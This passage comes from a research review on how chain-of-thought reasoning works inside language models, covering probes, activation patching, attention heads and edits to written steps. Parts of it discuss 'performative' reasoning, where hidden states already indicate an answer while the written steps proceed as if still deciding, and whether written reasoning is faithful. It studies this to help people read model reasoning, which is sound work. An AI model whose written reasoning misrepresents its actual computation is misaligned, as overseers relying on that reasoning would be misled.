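Another test compared each span's probe score with the scores of two other spans, one that used similar words for a different operation and one that used different words for the same operation. If the probe mainly detected vocabulary, the span with similar words should have the closer score. For all eight operations, the span with the same operation had the closer score in the median case. This result was statistically clear for five of them, including decomposition and deduction, but not for recall, algebra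 or arithmetic.

Jeong and colleagues then compared hidden states for the same word in different operations. Deduction and decomposition spans share common words such as "so", "that" and "the". In the early layers of Qwen3 8B, the hidden states for these words were mostly mixed together. In the middle and later layers they separated according to the operation around them, and in the last layer they became more mixed again. The researchers show this in plots but don't measure the separation. Some separation is expected because attention adds information from the surrounding text to every token. The hidden state for "the" would probably also differ between a recipe and a contract.

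The probe's scores also become more even across a span from the early layers to the middle layers. In early layers, a few tokens score much higher than the rest, as they would if the probe relied on cue words. A method that looks for one very active feature at one token could easily miss information spread across the span.

### Blocking the preceding text

To find out where this information comes from, Jeong and colleagues reran the model on the same solution and stopped the first token of a span from attending to the 30 tokens before it. In the test that included a comparison with fiction, the token's score for its operation fell by 0.44 on average. The fall was statistically significant for five operations, but not for decomposition, deduction or algebra.

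The comparison used similar probes trained on passages from a *Harry Potter* novel, labelled as questions, responses, assertions, speculation or information. Blocking the preceding text raised their average score by 0.04, which is consistent with no effect. However, these probes averaged only 0.55 across layers before blocking, compared with 0.94 for the reasoning operations, so their scores had less room to fall.

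The result shows that the hidden state at the start of a step already reflects what kind of step follows, and that this information depends partly on the text just before the step. Because a word such as "So" could begin almost any step, the word itself can't supply this information. But Jeong and colleagues measured only the probe's score, and didn't test whether blocking the text changed the next step or the final answer.

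The probes also identify the kind of step better than its correctness. In solutions with wrong final answers, they scored 0.955 on steps that contained a factual error and 0.971 on steps of the same kinds that didn't. A model can therefore represent that it is doing arithmetic even when it gets the sum wrong.

These findings are compatible with those of Ma and colleagues. A single SAE feature chosen by a difference in activation is weak evidence that a model represents reasoning, because phrases typical of reasoning can often produce the same difference. Patterns across the whole hidden state are better evidence because they survive several controls for vocabulary. Jeong and colleagues show that the information is present in the hidden state, but they did not steer the model with their directions, so their results don't show whether the model uses it.

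The closest evidence that a model uses these features comes from the hybrid models of Venhoff and colleagues, which improved most when the added vector matched the category of the reasoning step. But the improvement may have depended on the words the model wrote, because the researchers had trained the vectors to promote particular words.

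## When the answer forms: before the written steps or during them

The steps a model writes can help produce its answer only if that answer hasn't already formed by the end of the question. Researchers can look for when the answer forms by using probes that try to read it from hidden states at successive points, from the question to the end of the CoT. In the apple problem, a probe might find 9 as soon as the model has read the question, or only after the model has written "23 − 20 = 3".

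Whether or not a probe detects the answer before the written steps, the result wouldn't be conclusive. The probe can detect an answer that the model later abandons or works out again, and it can miss one that the hidden states contain in a form the probe can't read.

### Sums the model hasn't written yet

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) used small arithmetic problems whose intermediate values are all known. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three solved examples showed the models how to write the steps. For this problem, a model would copy the equations, work out that B = 5, substitute 5 into the first equation and get A = 6. Nearly all the models solved almost every problem this way.

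For each token position, layer and variable, the researchers trained a separate linear probe on 10,000 problems to predict the variable's value. They treated a value as computed by the first position where a probe in any layer predicted it correctly in more than 90% of 2,000 new problems. There are only about 110 ways to add or subtract two digits and get a single digit, so a probe could memorise the results. To guard against this, the researchers kept equations from the training problems out of the new ones.

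The table gives the highest accuracy of any probe, in per cent, before and after Qwen2.5 7B began to write its steps.

| Problem | Value | Operations needed | Before the steps | During the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 | B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| | A | 1 | 35.8 | 100 |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | B | 1 | 50.5 | 100 |
| | A | 2 | 17.9 | 97.4 |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | C | 1 | 50.6 | 100 |
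| | B | 2 | 22.6 | 100 |
| | A | 3 | 18.1 | 100 |

Before the model wrote any steps, the probes could reliably read only a value that the question stated outright. For values that take one operation to compute, their accuracy reached at most about half. For final answers that take two or three operations, it was around 18%, probably little better than always predicting the most common digit. During the steps, the values became readable in the order of the written lines, and B typically became readable just before the model wrote it. In nine models, accuracy for B in the second problem ranged from 29% to 67% before the steps and was at least 95% during them.

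The group's earlier preprint concluded that models solve single-step subproblems before the CoT begins and leave only multi-step calculations for the CoT. In the published version, the models do every calculation the answer needs during the CoT, including the single-step ones. The published version doesn't explain the change. Separating the training equations from the test equations is one possible reason, if the preprint's probes could memorise sums.

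The difference also depends on how we interpret an accuracy of 50%, which is well above guessing but far below the 90% threshold. The model may have computed B for only some problems, or the probe may have done part of the addition itself from the two digits it could read.

A problem with an unnecessary equation, C = 4 + 5, suggests that this partial information isn't preparation for the answer. Before the steps, the probes read C 44% of the time and B, which the answer needs, 48% of the time. Kudo and colleagues take the low figure for C as a sign that the model avoids unnecessary work, but the figure for B was nearly as low. The gap widened only later, when the model wrote out B and never mentioned C.

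### Fewer written steps, more work in advance

Qwen2.5 7B seems to compute more before writing when it isn't going to write out the full steps. Kudo and colleagues repeated the second problem with examples that gave only the results ("B = 5, A = 6"), and again with examples that gave only the final answer. Before any output, the probes could read A in 17.9% of problems with the full steps, 34.8% with only the results and 40.8% with only the final answer. For B, the figures were 50.5%, 69.7% and 69.1%.

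The model answered 77.8% of the problems correctly without writing any steps, so it can usually do both operations internally. But it appears to leave more of the work until later when the examples show written steps. An answer that forms during the CoT therefore doesn't prove that the model needed the CoT to find it. Here, the steps raised accuracy to nearly 100%, so they were necessary for fewer than a quarter of the problems.

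### Copying states from another sum

Kudo and colleagues used activation patching to find out which parts of the text the answer depends on. They ran Qwen2.5 7B on one problem, such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4, and saved its hidden states. They then copied the states for one equation, four layers at a time, into a run on another problem, such as A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3. They counted a patch as successful if the next digit the model wrote was correct for the first problem.

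When the model was about to write the value of B, patching B's equation in the question had almost no effect, but patching the copy of that equation in the CoT changed the digit. When the model was about to put that value into the equation for A, patching the line "B = 4" changed what it wrote, while patching the sum before that line had no effect. The model seems to look up the result it has just written instead of redoing the sum. In models outside the Qwen family, the equation in the question had a weak effect on the written value of B.

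Kudo and colleagues conclude that the CoT is faithful, meaning that the written steps reflect the computation that leads to the answer. But the experiment's design makes that result likely. The model copies "B = 1 + 3" into its CoT just before solving it, so it always has a nearer version of the equation than the one in the question. The researchers also kept the rest of the text fixed during each patch, so if a patch changed B early on, the model would still read the old digits in later lines. The experiment therefore measures only each line's direct effect, not any effect that passes through later lines. A fairer test of early computation would patch the question in the short format, where the CoT doesn't repeat the equations, but the researchers used only probes on that format.

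The patches also can't distinguish the text explanation from the internal-state explanation. The hidden states at "B = 4" contain the written 4 as well as anything else the model has computed there, and a patch replaces both. Errors by the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, show that the written value can differ from the internal one. In one problem, probes decoded the correct value of B, 4, shortly before the model wrote 0.

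### Predicting success before the first token

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe can predict, before the model writes anything, whether its CoT will end in a correct answer. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on algebra questions from AQuA, Chinese school exercises (Cn-k12) and olympiad problems. For each model and dataset, they collected 10,000 training problems and 1,000 test problems, balanced so that the model solved half. They trained the probe, a small neural network, to predict success from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

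A prompt's wording alone can also indicate whether a model will succeed. To measure this, the researchers trained the same kind of network on the output of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, which received only the prompt text. Guessing would score 50%.

| Problems | Llama: text only | Llama: hidden state | Mistral: text only | Mistral: hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 53.5% | 60.0% | 60.1% | 64.7% |
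| Cn-k12 | 66.2% | 69.1% | 65.5% | 67.1% |
| Olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 68.8% | 71.8% |

The hidden states predicted success better than the text-only classifier in all six comparisons, by 1.6 to 7.3 points. With 1,000 test problems, the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The hidden-state scores also seem to come from whichever layer did best, which favours them slightly. The text-only classifier's results show that much of what predicts success is visible in the question.

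A probe can predict whether the model will succeed without detecting the answer, because it can detect how difficult the problem is instead. Suppose half the problems are easy and the model solves 75% of them, while it solves 25% of the hard ones (these numbers are invented). A probe that detects only difficulty would predict success on every easy problem and failure on every hard one. It would be right 75% of the time, about as good as the best result in the table, without containing any information about the answers. The comparison with BERT doesn't rule this out, because a larger model may be better at recognising hard problems.

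The probe seems more likely to be detecting a problem's difficulty than an answer the model has already found. If it were detecting answers, it should do best on easy problems. But for Llama, it did best on the olympiad problems, of which the model normally solves 22%, and worst on AQuA, of which it solves 62%. The length limit may also have helped the probe. Afzal and colleagues stopped every solution at 512 tokens, and Llama's olympiad solutions averaged 402, so many of them probably ended without an answer. A probe could then predict failure by detecting which problems need long solutions. In both models, success was easier to predict on datasets with longer solutions.

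For Llama on the olympiad problems, the prediction was no better at the end of the solution (75.9%) than before it began (76.4%). The hidden states partway through were also more similar to the final ones than on AQuA. Afzal and colleagues suggest that the early states might already contain the final answer. They tested this on 100 problems from each dataset by interrupting Llama and telling it to give the answer if it already had it.

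When interrupted, the model mostly gave different answers from the ones it gave when it could finish. On the olympiad problems, 21 of 100 answers matched after 30% of the solution and 28 after half of it. At the halfway point, 22 answers were correct, compared with 19 without CoT and 33 at 99%. These figures probably understate what the model had worked out, because only 57 answers matched even at 99%, so the interruption itself must have disrupted its answers. But they provide little evidence that a probe with 76% accuracy was detecting an answer the model had already formed.

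### Early answers on easy questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried to read the answer itself in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They used a corrected version of MMLU, where many questions mainly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, 198 of the harder GPQA questions. Each question has four options, so a probe has to predict only a letter. At successive points in the CoT, the researchers tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways:

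- A probe predicted the letter from the model's hidden states.
- Forced answering ended the CoT at that point and made the model choose a letter immediately.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the CoT so far and inferred which letter the model would choose, or replied that the text didn't show one yet.

An ordinary linear probe, which reads one token's hidden state, predicted R1's MMLU answers correctly only 32% of the time, where guessing would get 25%. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each position and combines the hidden states of all the tokens so far. This probe's accuracy averaged 88% over the whole chain of thought. This suggests that the model represents its current answer at only some tokens.

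A probe that combines so many hidden states might work out the answer itself. Boppana and colleagues checked for this by training an identical probe on random labels, which scored close to chance. This is a weak control, because any probe would do badly after such training. Better evidence against this possibility is that in R1, the probes failed before about layer 20 and succeeded in most later layers, even though the earlier layers also contain information about the question's words.

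On MMLU, the probe and forced answering often predicted the final choice from the start of the CoT, while Gemini couldn't infer it until later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call a CoT performative when the model keeps writing as if it were still deciding, although its hidden states already indicate a confident answer. Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, says in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that the term isn't meant to imply deception.

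They measured this by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose over the chain of thought. If the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% while Gemini's rises from 30% to 95%, the rates differ by 0.55. If the probe's rises from 40% to 80% and Gemini's from 30% to 70%, the difference is zero, even though the probe is always 10 points ahead (both examples are invented).

| Model and benchmark | Probe and Gemini | Forced answering and Gemini |
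|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between the benchmarks is very large for R1 and smaller for GPT-OSS. Some of the gap on MMLU arises because the researchers instructed Gemini not to solve the question and to give no answer if the text was unclear. The probes also had an advantage on MMLU because the researchers trained them on it and applied them to GPQA-Diamond without further training. Forced answering needs no training, but it shows the same contrast.

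Smaller models seem to find their answers later on the same questions. Boppana and colleagues trained probes on four models distilled from R1. Average probe accuracy over the whole CoT on MMLU was 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 64% for 7 billion, 72% for 14 billion and 73% for 32 billion, compared with 88% for R1 itself. For the smallest model, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the CoT. The figures for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models are less certain because the probes failed in many of their layers, possibly due to unstable training.

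### Changes of mind

Even on MMLU, fewer than half of each model's solutions showed an early answer. The probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% from beginning to end in 215 of R1's 522 solutions and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514. In one of these R1 solutions, to a history question about the term "New World Order", R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probability the probe gave the final answer hardly changed.

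On a question about the output of a Python 3 program, however, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence in that answer rose to 90% as R1 worked through the options. At step 38, R1's text mentioned a difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. Anyone who had stopped the model when the probe reached 90% would have wrongly concluded that its answer was final.

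Boppana and colleagues also counted the steps where a model backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realisation. These steps were more common in solutions where the probe's prediction shifts substantially, but the difference is weaker than their claim that such steps appear "almost exclusively" there. R1 made such a change in 2.0% of steps in the consistently confident solutions and 4.5% in the others, and GPT-OSS in 5.3% and 9.6%. The timing was inconsistent. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a shift in the probe as in other stretches, but not on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed with the length of the stretch. It is therefore unclear whether the hidden states usually change before the text or after it.

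### Difficulty and the number of operations

A model is more likely to settle on its answer before writing any steps when the question is easy for it. Kudo and colleagues mention a similar difference in earlier work by Kyle Cox, where a probe could predict the final answer from the end of the prompt on sports questions but did poorly on a logical deduction task. CoT also helps least on tasks like the sports questions and most on tasks like logical deduction.

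"Difficulty" here includes at least specialised knowledge and the number of reasoning steps. GPQA-Diamond requires more of both than MMLU, and a larger model has more knowledge and usually more layers. The arithmetic problems better separate the effects of knowledge and reasoning steps, because every model in that study can add two digits. On those problems, the answer became harder to read in advance as the number of operations grew, which suggests that serial computation matters apart from knowledge.

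Answers that form during the written steps are compatible with all three explanations of CoT. The arithmetic results fit the computation explanation least well, because each value became readable at the line that calculates it, while the unnecessary value never became readable, however many tokens the model wrote. But Kudo and colleagues didn't vary the number of tokens separately from their content.

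### From a readable answer to its use

Forced answering gives better evidence than probing that a model doesn't need the rest of its CoT, because the model has to answer without it. Stopping early gives similar evidence. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95% and took the probe's answer, they used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. According to Goodfire, the same rule used 33% fewer tokens on GPQA-Diamond with no loss of accuracy, so the last part of the CoT was often unnecessary even on hard questions.

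These results show that the model could have answered earlier, but not where its answer comes from when it writes the whole CoT. R1 might keep the early answer and write the steps around it. It might also derive the answer again from the steps and get the same result, in which case a mistake in the steps could still change its answer. A probe would give the same reading in both cases. Two tests can help tell them apart, but Boppana and colleagues ran neither. One is to edit the written steps, and the other is to overwrite the early answer in the hidden states and let the model write freely.

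## How hidden states and attention heads carry one step to the next

If a model uses its written steps, later positions have to get information from them, mostly through attention. Each layer has several parallel attention heads, each with its own learned rule for which earlier positions to attend to and what to copy from them. Some researchers have looked for the heads that link one step to the next, and others have copied hidden states out of a CoT run to see how much of the solution those states contain.

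### The iteration head

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, describe the simplest known mechanism of this kind. They trained small transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer, on tasks that go through a list and keep updating a result:

s_t = F(s_{t−1}, x_t).

Here x_t is item number t, s_t is the running result after that item, and F is the task's rule. In the parity task, the items are 0s and 1s, and the running result is 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. The running result starts at s_0 = 0, and F gives 0 when its two inputs match and 1 when they differ. Each training example contained a list, an end marker and then every running result in order, so the models learned to write the steps without a special prompt.

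For the list 1, 0, 1, 1, the items are at positions 1 to 4 and the end marker is at position 5, not counting a first token that names the task. Once the model has written the running results 1 and 1, its latest token is at position 7. It then produces the next result as follows.

1. The first layer's head attends to the end marker and fetches its position, 5.
2. The first layer's feed-forward network computes 7 − 5 + 1 = 3, which means that the third item is due.
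3. The second layer's head attends to position 3 and fetches the item there, a 1.
4. The second layer's feed-forward network compares this item with the last running result, which is also 1. They match, so the model writes 0.

The table shows all four steps.

| Position of latest token | Item due | Item fetched | Last running result | Model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (end marker) | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 0 (start) | 1 |
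| 6 | 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last digit gives the answer, which is that the list contains an odd number of 1s (three). Cabannes and colleagues call this attention pattern an iteration head, although it needs a head in each of two layers. The same two layers can make every update because each digit the model writes is fed back into the first layer. Without the written digits, a transformer would need more layers to make more updates, or would have to compute the result from the whole list at once.

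In the trained models, the two heads attended almost entirely to the expected positions, whatever the items were. Accuracy stayed perfect when the researchers blocked all other attention, but fell to nearly random when they blocked attention to the end marker or to the item due to be processed. They also trained a model to copy lists, then retrained only its second feed-forward network on parity, and it reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data. The attention heads therefore find the right inputs and the feed-forward network applies the rule, so the same heads can serve different tasks.

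Not every model learned this mechanism. When the hidden states had few dimensions, some models used a second-layer head that attended only to every other item. A single-layer model also learned to write correct running results for parity, so it must have used a different mechanism. With the smallest hidden states, which had 32 dimensions, models did better answering directly than writing the steps, probably because counting up to 32 ones is easier than locating each item.

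In an iteration head, the written digit carries everything the next step needs from the previous one, which fits the text explanation. If a row of dots replaced the written digits, the second layer would still get an item from the list but would have no running result to combine it with. But these models were trained only on such lists, always with the same steps. A language model has many more heads, and it can often reach the same word another way, using the question.

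### Several routes to the same word

*How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) is an early head-by-head analysis of CoT in a full-sized language model, Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers and 1,024 heads. The problems are about invented creatures, so the model has to take the facts from the prompt and not from memory. In one problem, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and the question is whether Max is bright. After six solved examples, the model writes out the facts in a useful order and draws two conclusions, "Max is a tumpus" and "Max is bright".

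The researchers divided these solutions into ten parts of three kinds: choosing what to write about next, copying a fact and drawing a conclusion. The heads that mattered for drawing conclusions were nearly sufficient for all three kinds, though the researchers had expected each kind to have its own heads. For each part, they replaced the outputs of 475 to 663 other heads with averages, and the model kept 88–100% of its accuracy.

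Each attention head's output was converted into token scores to find the heads that supply the next word. At every part of the solution, several heads gave the correct word the highest score, and all of these heads were in layer 16 or later.

They then traced where these heads got the word. When the model is about to complete "Max is a" with "tumpus", that word is in the question and in the line the model has just written. Some heads copied it from the question, others from that line, and some from the solved examples, where the same invented word had an unrelated role. Heads that copied from the model's own text appeared mostly where the model was drawing a conclusion, while the facts it copied later came from the question.

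Llama 2 does attend to its own steps, but it also has routes that bypass them. Dutta and colleagues traced the routes without blocking any of them, so they can't say how much the answer depends on each one. They avoided blocking because when one head stops working, others often take over, and the output may not change.

They also found that attention heads change role around the middle of the network. Up to about layer 16, heads mainly moved information between related words. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from two hidden states whether the prompt had linked the two creatures, and it did best in layers 10–15. A linear probe failed at this, so the information was not in a simple form. In the second half, the heads followed the prompt more closely and less often favoured word pairs familiar from training. This half also contains the heads that supply the next word. It is uncertain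 whether other models have the same division, since the study covered one model with one fixed style of solution and left out the feed-forward networks.

*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, similarly describes CoT as a mixture of sequential steps, parallel shortcuts and occasional justifications after the fact.

### Copying the outputs of single heads

Patching a head's output can show whether the head affects the answer, which tracing alone can't. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, August 2026) reports patching head outputs in Qwen 2.5 0.5B on 32 problems from SVAMP. Each prompt began with one solved example, which showed the steps for CoT prompting and only the answer for direct prompting. Both kinds of run introduced the final answer with "The answer is", so the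 researchers had a matching position in each.

They went through the written steps token by token. At each token they took the output of each head, one at a time, and put it into the same head of the direct run at the position where the model is about to give its answer. They compared the results in two ways. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much two runs differ in the probabilities they give the next token, from 0 for no difference to 0.693. The other measure is the share of the gap between the two runs that a patch closes:

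share closed = (M_patched − M_direct) / (M_CoT − M_direct),

where M is the score of the correct token minus the highest score of any other token.

Patching one head at a time changed little, so the researchers grouped the source tokens by part of speech, picked the three most effective heads for each group and patched them all together. This reduced the average divergence from 0.387 to 0.242. Head outputs from the CoT of a different problem had a smaller effect, and random activations didn't reproduce the effect. Outputs from another problem are unlikely to have carried the right answer, so some of what the patches transferred must be general. That general information could just be how to format an answer after an example with steps.

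The chosen heads differed a lot between problems, partly because the method assigns more heads to solutions with more parts of speech. For two problems with one addition each, it chose 22 heads and 9 heads, with only four in common. Across all 32 problems, each version of the method that used real CoT outputs chose between 89 and 99 of the model's 336 heads, mostly in the middle layers. Layer 14 of 24 came up most often, but it did so too when the researchers chose heads by their response to random activations, so it may just be the layer where interference has the most effect.

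The benefit varied just as much. On one multiplication problem the patched run almost matched the CoT run, with a divergence of 0.002, but the model had got that problem wrong with CoT too. On one subtraction problem the divergence was 0.630, close to the maximum. Since CoT solved only 21 of the 32 problems, moving a run closer to CoT doesn't always move it closer to the right answer.

In a separate experiment, Dura and colleagues set the outputs of the chosen heads to zero and measured accuracy on the two kinds of prompt and on bare sums such as "14 + 312 =". The table gives the number of correct answers out of 32 for heads chosen by divergence.

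| Heads set to zero | Bare sums | Direct prompting | CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Chosen with CoT from the same problem | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Chosen with CoT from another problem | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Chosen with random activations | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Picked at random | 11 | 5 | 12 |

The model solved no problems with CoT after losing the heads chosen from the same problem. Losing randomly picked heads did much less damage. However, losing the heads that had responded most to random activations was nearly as damaging, leaving 4 correct answers out of 32, and the difference between 0 and 4 could be chance. For heads chosen by the other measure, the gap was wider, with 2 and 9 correct answers. The model also did worse on the bare sums, so the chosen heads seem to do general work, including arithmetic, that a CoT answer also needs. In some failures that had little to do with reasoning,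 the model left out the phrase "The answer is" or mixed in material from the solved example.

### Features from a prompt with worked examples

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, patched SAE features instead of heads. They used two Pythia models, which are open models for research, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. For each GSM8K problem, the CoT prompt had three worked examples before the question, and the direct prompt had only the question. The researchers took the hidden state of each prompt's last token in layer 2 and rewrote it as SAE features. They then gave a chosen set of features in the direct run the activations from the CoT run:

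aᵢ = aᵢ(CoT) for the chosen features, and aᵢ = aᵢ(direct) for the rest.

They converted the result back into a hidden state, ran the remaining layers, and measured the change in the correct answer's log probability.

The patches raised this probability significantly in the larger model but had no reliable effect in the smaller one. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a threshold of scale, but two models are too few to show where such a threshold lies or whether size explains the difference. They also compared the features that differed most between the prompts with randomly chosen features, and concluded that the useful information is spread over many features. But if random features also work, the effect may depend little on which concepts the features represent.

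A higher log-probability doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers. If the probability of the right answer rises from 0.1% to 1% (invented numbers), the log-probability rises by 2.3, but the model still gets the problem wrong almost every time. Worked examples may also make every number more likely, including the wrong ones. The features are another problem, because the researchers trained a separate SAE on each kind of prompt, and a feature in one SAE needn't correspond to the same-numbered feature in the other. In describing the swap, they refer only to "the SAE encoder", so it isn't clear whether both runs used the same one.

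The researchers recorded these hidden states before the model had written any steps, so the experiment tests how worked examples affect a model that is about to answer. Wei and colleagues had found that worked examples hardly improved accuracy when the steps came after the answer. Whatever the examples activate is therefore probably a small part of why CoT helps.

### Answers recovered from failed solutions

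Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, took hidden states from the steps themselves, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. They copied the states of CoT tokens, one at a time, into a run in which the model answers without CoT. Mehrafarin and Konstas used the same method with three late layers. In this study, the researchers put each state into the same layer it came from and covered every second layer and the last one.

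The direct prompt included an instruction to give only the final number. With this prompt and no patch, Llama solved 8.7% of the problems, compared with 84.6% with CoT, and Qwen solved 19.8%, compared with 89.2%.

At least one patch produced the right answer for 99.5% of the problems with Llama and 99.7% with Qwen. Patching recovered all but six of the 211 problems on which Llama's CoT had failed. The paper's title is based on this result, but "at least one" is a very generous standard. In a sample of 100 problems, about 65,000 patches succeeded, an average of 650 per problem. Since roughly a quarter of all patches succeed, there must have been over two thousand attempts per problem.

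The share of patches that work is more informative. Its median was 8% when Llama's written solution was wrong, and the share was usually much higher when the solution was right. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect solution, the correct one has the higher share about 82% of the time.

As a control, the researchers took the successful patches from the 100 problems and turned each state towards a random direction without changing its length. The first row of the table gives the cosine similarity to the original state, where 1 means unchanged and 0 means entirely random.

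| Similarity to original state | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that still succeed | 100% | 82.5% | 67.0% | 33.3% | 20.7% |

The content of the state clearly matters, but patching in a random vector, which contains nothing about the problem, still worked a fifth of the time. At that rate, random vectors alone would produce about 130 successes for an average problem in the sample. Mehrafarin and colleagues don't report how many problems random vectors solved at least once, and it could be a large share.

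### What the patched model writes

A random vector can help, probably because it disrupts the instruction to give only a number, and the model then starts to work through the problem. Many of the real patches had the same effect. The table shows the percentage of each kind of output Llama wrote after patches from the first and last quarters of its solutions, and how often each kind was correct.

| Output after the patch | First quarter | Last quarter | Correct overall |
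|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution in words | 21.9 | 9.8 | 62.5 |
| Mostly equations | 19.5 | 15.3 | 51.8 |
| One shortened step | 8.6 | 5.9 | 36.6 |
| Answer only | 32.9 | 48.6 | 10.8 |
| No usable answer | 17.1 | 20.5 | 0–3 |

When the patched model gave only an answer, it was right 10.8% of the time, barely above the 8.7% without a patch. Patching worked mainly when it made the model write steps again, much like feature 8629, which also made Llama write a solution despite the prompt. Patches from the last quarter raised the accuracy of answers without steps to 15.3%, so some late states probably carried the result.

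Patches from early in a solution worked best, which supports the same conclusion. For Llama, success fell from 33.6% with patches from the first quarter of a solution to 22.0% with patches from the last. When Llama could write long enough outputs, it solved up to 80% of the problems with the best single combination of position and layer from the first quarter, but no more than 24% with any combination from the later quarters. The probes on arithmetic problems showed that the model has seldom finished the calculation early in a solution, so these states are unlikely to contain the answer and more likely to contain the start of a good solution.

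Success also depended on the kind of token a patch came from. Patches from verbs succeeded most often, at 41.8% for Llama and 47.4% for Qwen, followed by patches from the people and objects in the problem. Patches from numbers used in a calculation succeeded least often, at 13.2% and 11.5%. A state taken from a verb often made Llama write a full solution, while one taken from a number usually made it write just another number. This explains only part of the gap, because even when a state from a number led to a full solution, the solution was less often correct.

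Patches worked better in the middle and late layers than in the early ones. The best layer in Llama was 17 of 32. In Qwen it was the last, layer 28, where 35.3% of patches succeeded. A patch in the last layer can change only the first token of the reply, so the model generated the rest of the recovered solution by continuing from that token.

### Where the copied information comes from

Even if patching a hidden state transferred an answer outright, that would not rule out the text explanation. Suppose a model has written "23 − 20 = 3" and then "3 + 6 =". Its hidden state at the second equals sign may well contain 9, and copying that state into a direct run could produce 9 without any written steps. The state would then be sufficient for the answer, but the model built it by attending to the 3 it had written. Copying the state therefore also copies information from the text, so the text explanation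 predicts the same result.

All the hidden states that Mehrafarin and colleagues copied come from runs with many written steps. Back-patching on two-hop questions didn't have this problem, because the model had never written the bridge entity.

Their failed solutions seem to avoid this problem, because a state taken from incorrect text still leads to the right answer. In one of them, a bamboo plant is 20 feet tall, grows 30 inches a day and has to reach 600 inches. Llama converted 20 feet to 240 inches but didn't subtract this from 600 before dividing by 30, so it got 20 days. The researchers copied the layer 7 state at the word "find" from this solution into the direct run. The model then converted the height, subtracted 240 from 600, divided by 30 and got the correct answer, 12 days.

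The patched run still had the question in its prompt and wrote out the missing subtraction before it answered, so the result doesn't show that the answer was already in the model's hidden states. The failed solution was also partly right, so a state taken from it could reflect correct text. Stronger evidence would be cases where a state taken after the mistake made the model give the right answer at once, but the researchers don't report how often that happened. To tell whether the answer came from the hidden states or the text, an experimenter has to make the two disagree, for example by editing a written value.

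## What happens when the written steps are altered

Editing a written value, such as the 3 in the apple problem, means the text no longer matches the hidden states from before the edit. If the final answer changes to match the edit, the written value influenced it more than those hidden states did.

Researchers have altered written steps in three different places, and each alteration tests a different claim:

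- Altering the solved examples in a prompt tests whether a model needs correct examples in order to reason correctly itself.
- Altering the solutions in the training data tests whether a model must learn from meaningful steps to benefit from writing steps.
- Altering the solution a model is currently writing tests whether the model uses what it has written.

Only edits to the current solution test the text explanation directly.

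### Changing a carry

The best evidence for the text explanation comes from Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B to multiply large numbers. When they trained it to give only the answer, its accuracy began to drop at three-digit numbers, and it failed completely on larger ones. It was almost always right when they trained it to write out the digit-by-digit steps taught in school.

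The researchers then took problems with two four-digit numbers, replaced one number in the model's written steps with a random one, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. In one case, the model was multiplying 8493 by 7, starting from the last digit, and they changed the first carry from 2 to 4.

| Step | Original | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 7 | 21: digit 1, carry 2 | digit 1, carry changed to 4 |
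| 9 × 7 + carry | 65: digit 5, carry 6 | 67: digit 7, carry 6 |
| 4 × 7 + carry | 34: digit 4, carry 3 | 34: digit 4, carry 3 |
| 8 × 7 + carry | 59: digit 9, carry 5 | 59: digit 9, carry 5 |
| Result | 59451 | 59471 |

The model wrote 59471. If the whole problem is 8493 × 8877, the edit should also raise the final product by 20, from 75,392,361 to 75,392,381. The model could have recalculated the correct carry from the 3 and the 7, which were still in the text, but it used the edited one.

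In 7,383 of 9,999 multiplication problems (74%), the final answer changed exactly as expected from the edit. Kudo and colleagues kept the later lines fixed in their patching experiments. Here the model rewrote those lines, so this test also captures effects that spread through them.

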